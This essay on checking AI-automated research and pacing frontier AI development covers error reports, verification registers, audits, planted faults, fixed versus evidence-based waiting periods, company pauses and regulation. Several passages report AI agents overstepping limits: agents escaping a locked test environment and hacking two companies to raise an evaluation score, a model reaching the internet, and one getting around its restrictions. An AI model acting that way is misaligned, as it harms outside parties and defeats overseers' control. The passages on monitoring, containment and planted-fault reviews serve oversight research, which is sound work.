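The risk is too many weak reports. AI can now produce plausible criticisms for almost nothing, and someone has to judge each one. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and the researchers had to check each one by hand to see which were real. A small charge for wrong reports, like Houston's dollar, would discourage guessing. The laboratory would also have to stop people from earning rewards for errors they or their agents introduced.

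### Keep a register of what has been checked

Corrections often fail to reach the people who need them, which is why studies that failed to replicate are still cited. Automated research can spread a mistake faster because agents build on each other's results within hours. In OpenAI's October release, one sign error invalidated three manuscripts.

*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* proposes a shared register of checks on academic research, and a laboratory could keep its own. Each entry would name the exact claim and version, who checked it, what evidence they found, and whether they used AI. It would also rate the depth of the check on an eight-level scale, from a note on the claim's relevance to its successful use in later work. Running the code and repeating the experiment with new data would be separate levels, so that ten quick checks couldn't be counted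 as one thorough audit. Reviewers would record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, which helps keep their mistakes independent.

When a claim failed, the laboratory would follow the links and mark everything built on it as doubtful. Suppose three results use the failed claim, three more use each of those, and three more use each of those in turn. Then 39 results need to be reviewed again, which is most of a week's checking. Agents could first repeat each analysis without the failed claim, so that reviewers could concentrate on the results that changed.

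Lean already does something like this for mathematics. If someone removes a false lemma from a library, every proof that used it stops compiling. Experimental claims depend on each other less strictly, and some links would never enter the register. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them appear related. The entries could also mislead people, who may read "checked" as "correct" without looking at the depth of the check.

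### Dividing fifty checks

These rules compete for the same reviewers. If a deep check takes as long as five ordinary ones, the laboratory in the example could divide its week like this:

| Use | Ordinary checks' worth of time | Total after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Deep checks of the results on which most depends | 25 | 60 deep checks |
| Random audits | 20 | 240 audits |
| Planted errors | 5 | 60 planted errors |

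If the reviewers catch half of all faults and the 240 audits find none, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of its results are faulty. Using all 50 checks for random audits would have lowered this bound to 1%. But the laboratory would then have had no estimate of d to justify the calculation, and would have checked the most important results only by chance.

How many deep checks a laboratory should do depends on what the results are for. When it is looking for promising ideas, it could do fewer, since an idea that fails wastes only some computing time. Before deciding to release a model, it should do more, and might have to postpone the decision until reviewers have read everything that supports it.

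### What has been tried

People already use parts of most of these rules, though seldom in automated research.

| Rule | Where people have tried it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the plan first | Registered reports; Anthropic's August study | Whether it suits open-ended research by agents |
| Check what others depend on | ERROR's choice of highly cited papers | Ranking claims by a recorded network of links |
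| Audit at random | Science Foundation Ireland's audits of laboratories | Whether audits improve research outside simulations |
| Plant errors | Houston's forensic laboratory | Planting them continually in research results |
| Use different checkers | Gujarat's pollution audits; pooled AI reviews | Separating model, data and incentives all at once |
| Pay for errors | ERROR; software security | Whether it lowers the error rate |
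| Keep a register | Lean's libraries | Following corrections through experimental claims |

*Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* also examined whether audits are feasible in academic biomedical laboratories. It argues that a laboratory's claim to use safeguards such as blinding is useful to others only if they can verify it. The same applies to an AI company that announces any of these rules.

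### How far the lessons of journals carry over

A laboratory can enforce rules on its AI agents that a journal can only ask authors to follow. It can make the agents save everything and can order a rerun the same day, whereas the cancer biology project often couldn't get the original data. Authors can take a rejected paper to another journal, but a laboratory can make its rejections final if it stops agents from resubmitting the same work until it passes.

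But a journal usually has little to gain from any particular result, whereas an AI company may lose money and fall behind its competitors if a safety test goes badly. Like the Gujarat factories, the company chooses and pays the people who measure it. Separate reporting lines reduce the pressure on reviewers, but the same executives may control both the quality team and the release date. This is a reason for outside inspection as well.

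The Gujarat reforms also relied on a second team being able to visit the same chimney and take another reading. Much alignment research has no equivalent check. When reviewers judge whether a set of tests would reveal a scheming model, they have no comparable measurement to check against, and nobody can pay them for accuracy until the answer is known. A laboratory can still plant errors in the arguments they review, but only errors that its own staff understand.

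The auditors' formula has a similar limit because it treats d as a single number. Reviewers may catch 80% of coding mistakes but none of the errors that follow from an assumption they share with the agents. For those errors d is zero, and 598 clean audits provide no more reassurance than one. Journals receive work from thousands of groups with different habits, so at least some authors are likely to doubt any given assumption. In a laboratory where copies of one model do most of the research, the people who design the checks have to build in that disagreement deliberately.

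## Matching the pace of AI research to the capacity to check it

An institution with more work than it can check has three choices: raise its capacity, check each item less deeply, or limit what comes in. Conferences have recruited thousands of reviewers, and arXiv has capped how many papers one person may submit. If an AI laboratory's agents still produce more than people can check after it hires reviewers and builds better tools, the laboratory has to accept shallower checks or slow its research down.

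Holding back new models makes more sense than capping the number of experiments. Each new model makes much of what a laboratory has learned about its agents' mistakes out of date. A cap on experiments would help little, because reviewers can ignore most results until someone wants to use them. The laboratory can set up a gate, a point where a model is held until someone approves it or a set time has passed. The gate can come before the model is trained further, used by staff, used to help build its successor, or released to the public.

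A check at release comes too late for some risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was still testing the technology internally at the time.

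### A request for tools to slow down

A week later, employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026), including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not asking for a slowdown now.

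The statement leaves open who would check what. Anthropic had already written in *When AI builds itself* that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Each laboratory would also need to verify that the others had stopped, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on laboratories to agree on a joint framework and work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. Under their statement, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), laboratories would need evidence of that progress before speeding up again. Someone would have to decide how to measure progress on safety against progress on capability.

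### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's own limits

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes how these would work. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the most advanced models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. They could block an internal training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators would have employee-like access to laboratories, much as bank supervisors have examiners on site.

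The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei has no objection to models that write code for filtering data. He thinks the danger would come from models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He therefore proposes a waiting period before anyone uses a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. The period would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

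Under the last principle, an agency would block models that reach a capability threshold without corresponding improvements in safety and security. In September, Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted weaker limits. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of data, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei says he could extend this delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week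 delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company has paused general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now has employee-like access at Anthropic. The team should be able to see far more than a public report would contain. But this access doesn't let them stop a training run, and Amodei describes the company's limits as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

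### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

OpenAI has stopped work several times this year. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company decided for itself when it had enough evidence to meet that condition.

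Near the end of that pause, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the procedure the company had adopted by November. A model has to pass one review before staff use it and another before public release. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the system stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research job's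 output within 35 seconds. A fast stop only limits the harm from problems that someone notices, and a mistaken conclusion can go unnoticed.

In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI also withdrew an internal model that worked on long tasks after the model got around its restrictions. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company built new tests from the failures it had seen, changed the model's training and then restored limited access. The new tests were clearly connected to the reason for the pause.

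OpenAI's management has made the final decision on safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has since been rewriting its safety rules, so this arrangement may change.

### Inspection by the European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission power to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their market access. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

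The Commission may have less power over research inside a laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the Act, covers the company's released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases involving attempts to get around oversight. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers think a research exemption puts internal testing outside the law. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting. Those cases could show how far the exemption extends.

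| | Who checks | What they may see | Whether they can refuse | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Models and internal work, with employee-like access for evaluators | Government could block training or release | 60–90 days or longer; separately, safety that matches capability |
| Anthropic's current limits | Its own staff, with a METR team inside | METR has employee-like access | Anthropic decides | 14 days for capabilities research; for the next pretraining run, its own satisfaction in January or later |
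| OpenAI's current gates | Internal reviewers and monitors | Internal safety evidence | Management could overrule its safety group under the 2025 framework | A completed review |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Models it evaluates | It can restrict market access and impose fines | No set wait |

### A number of days or a finished check

A fixed wait limits how quickly AI models can help build their successors. If every model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about four generations a year, however fast the research became. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. A laboratory could still use an older model during the wait, so progress would slow but wouldn't stop.

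But the number of days doesn't depend on how long the checks take. Suppose each check takes 30 days for half of all new models, 75 days for another 30%, and 150 days for the remaining 20%. The table compares three rules, assuming that every model eventually passes.

| Rule | Average wait | Models put to use before the checks are finished |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 75 days | 75 days | 20% |
| Wait until the checks are finished | 67.5 days | None |
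| Wait until the checks are finished, and at least 75 days | 90 days | None |

In this example, the evidence-based rule is both faster on average and safer than the fixed wait. It also gives the laboratory a reason to invest in checking. If twice as many reviewers could finish in half the time, hiring them would cut the average wait to about 34 days under the evidence-based rule, but the laboratory would gain nothing from it under the fixed wait. If models became harder to check, the evidence-based wait would lengthen without a change in the law.

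A fixed wait is also easy to verify, because an evaluator with access to a laboratory's records can see whether anyone used a new model for capabilities research in its first 14 days. Judging whether a safety review is complete is much harder. The journal reforms that worked mostly gave the checker a similarly simple comparison to make. A fixed wait also gives staff no reason to hurry the reviewers, since finishing early doesn't let them use the model for that research any sooner. If the wait ends with the last check, each day saved is worth money, and the reviewers will feel pressure to finish quickly.

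The third rule combines these advantages but makes the average wait longer. Amodei's plan is close to this rule because it includes both a minimum wait and thresholds that depend on safety. To make the evidence easier to judge, a laboratory could list the required checks and passing scores before it finishes training the model, as researchers do in a registered report. An outside evaluator would then compare the results with the list.

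The checks also have to account for repeated attempts after a failure. If a laboratory adjusts a model after each failure and repeats the same test, the model may eventually pass by luck. An unsafe model with a one-in-five chance of passing would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The evaluator should therefore count the attempts and use new tests after a failure. Alaga and Schuett have proposed requiring more evidence to resume work than was needed to continue it before the pause, but someone would still have to decide how much is enough.

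Nobody has shown that 14, 60 or 90 days is the right length. In the previous section's example, if every reviewer did random audits and caught half of all faults, reviewers who found no faults in 14 days could conclude only that fewer than about 6% of results are faulty. After 90 days, that limit would fall to just below 1%. But reviewers can't audit a new model's capabilities research while a rule prevents it from doing any. They could instead give the model finished projects with known answers and see whether it reaches the right conclusions.

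A laboratory could also test a waiting period against past faults by recording how long after training each serious fault in its earlier models was found. If 8 of 20 faults were found within 14 days and 17 within 90, a 90-day wait would have caught more than twice as many as a 14-day wait. The record would exclude faults that nobody has found yet, so it could make a wait look more effective than it was.

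### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Mandatory audits and licensed testers could have this effect by imposing costs that a leading laboratory can easily afford and a newcomer can't. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic.

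In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition encourages companies to take risks, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of a company that was winning the race. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading proves little about motive, but it suggests that investors didn't regard a voluntary delay as a serious loss.

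Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which reduces the burden on small competitors, and he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. These are good answers to the claim that the plan would simply block newcomers, but they don't settle who would choose and pay the evaluators, a problem that the reforms to Gujarat's pollution audits addressed. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If developers choose their own evaluators, those evaluators will have some reason to please them.

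### Rivals that don't wait

Laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing whether or not the others stop. Amodei estimates, as Parekh reports, that the top US laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If a Chinese laboratory never waited and progress was otherwise equal, a 90-day delay for each US model would use up that lead in two to four models. This is an upper estimate of the loss, because work with older models would continue during each delay.

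For this reason Amodei rejects a general pause and wants the longer wait to apply to competitors as well. Häggström thinks this falls far short of what the danger requires. He calculates that if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days in total, and the proposed legal wait would add roughly a year to a year and a half. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

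If Häggström is right about the danger, an extra three months is plainly not enough. But Anthropic argues that a unilateral pause would mainly change which company leads. The dispute depends partly on whether other companies would slow down if one did. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, although a critic quoted by Scientific American had earlier predicted that Musk would never slow down. Praising a proposal is much easier than delaying a model, so their responses are weak evidence that rivals would wait.

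Verification could change companies' incentives, because a company has less reason to fear falling behind if inspectors can confirm that its rivals have stopped. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for verification tools of this kind. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on capability that companies would raise only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement. Without either, each company would still have to trust the others.

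### Safety work that has to wait

A delay can also hold up safety research, because stronger models may be better at finding faults. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models finding a large share of them. Keeping the best model away from that work could leave weaknesses unfixed for longer.

Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work answers much of this objection, but it requires someone to decide which work qualifies. A better way to train models on unreliable labels might make them safer, more capable, or both. A laboratory could describe research as safety work mainly to avoid the wait. An evaluator could require staff to state the purpose of each exempt project beforehand and keep the project's results out of capabilities research until the wait is over. This would delay some useful methods but let safety researchers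 use the new model immediately.

### Keeping the checks from becoming a formality

Even mandatory checks can become routine paperwork, as trial registration sometimes has. AI evaluators may also lack agreed methods. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized an OpenAI proposal for leaving measurement methods, thresholds and assessing institutions largely undefined. OpenAI says it has since supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. New institutions will still need time to recruit qualified people.

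Planted faults would help here too. A laboratory could train a small model to misbehave in a known way and send it through the same review as a real one. If the evaluators approved it, the laboratory would know that the review was too weak to catch that kind of fault. It should also publish how many models failed each review. If none failed for several years, it would be hard to tell whether every model was safe or the review was a formality.

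### Resilience in society

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI may automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on the models' capabilities. They would put more effort into institutional reform and society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital with secure software and tested backups is safer from any AI-assisted attacker, including one using a model that no regulator has inspected.

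This is a strong reason to invest in resilience, since gates cover only the companies that accept them or fall under the law, but it is less clearly a reason to do without gates. Altman has suggested slowing AI development to give society "enough time" to "harden" against new capabilities, so a wait could support the preparation that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that people can verify and on open-ended ones. A laboratory that relies on AI to judge its own safety needs people to check the open-ended work, which is where they are most likely to run out of time under a fixed deadline.
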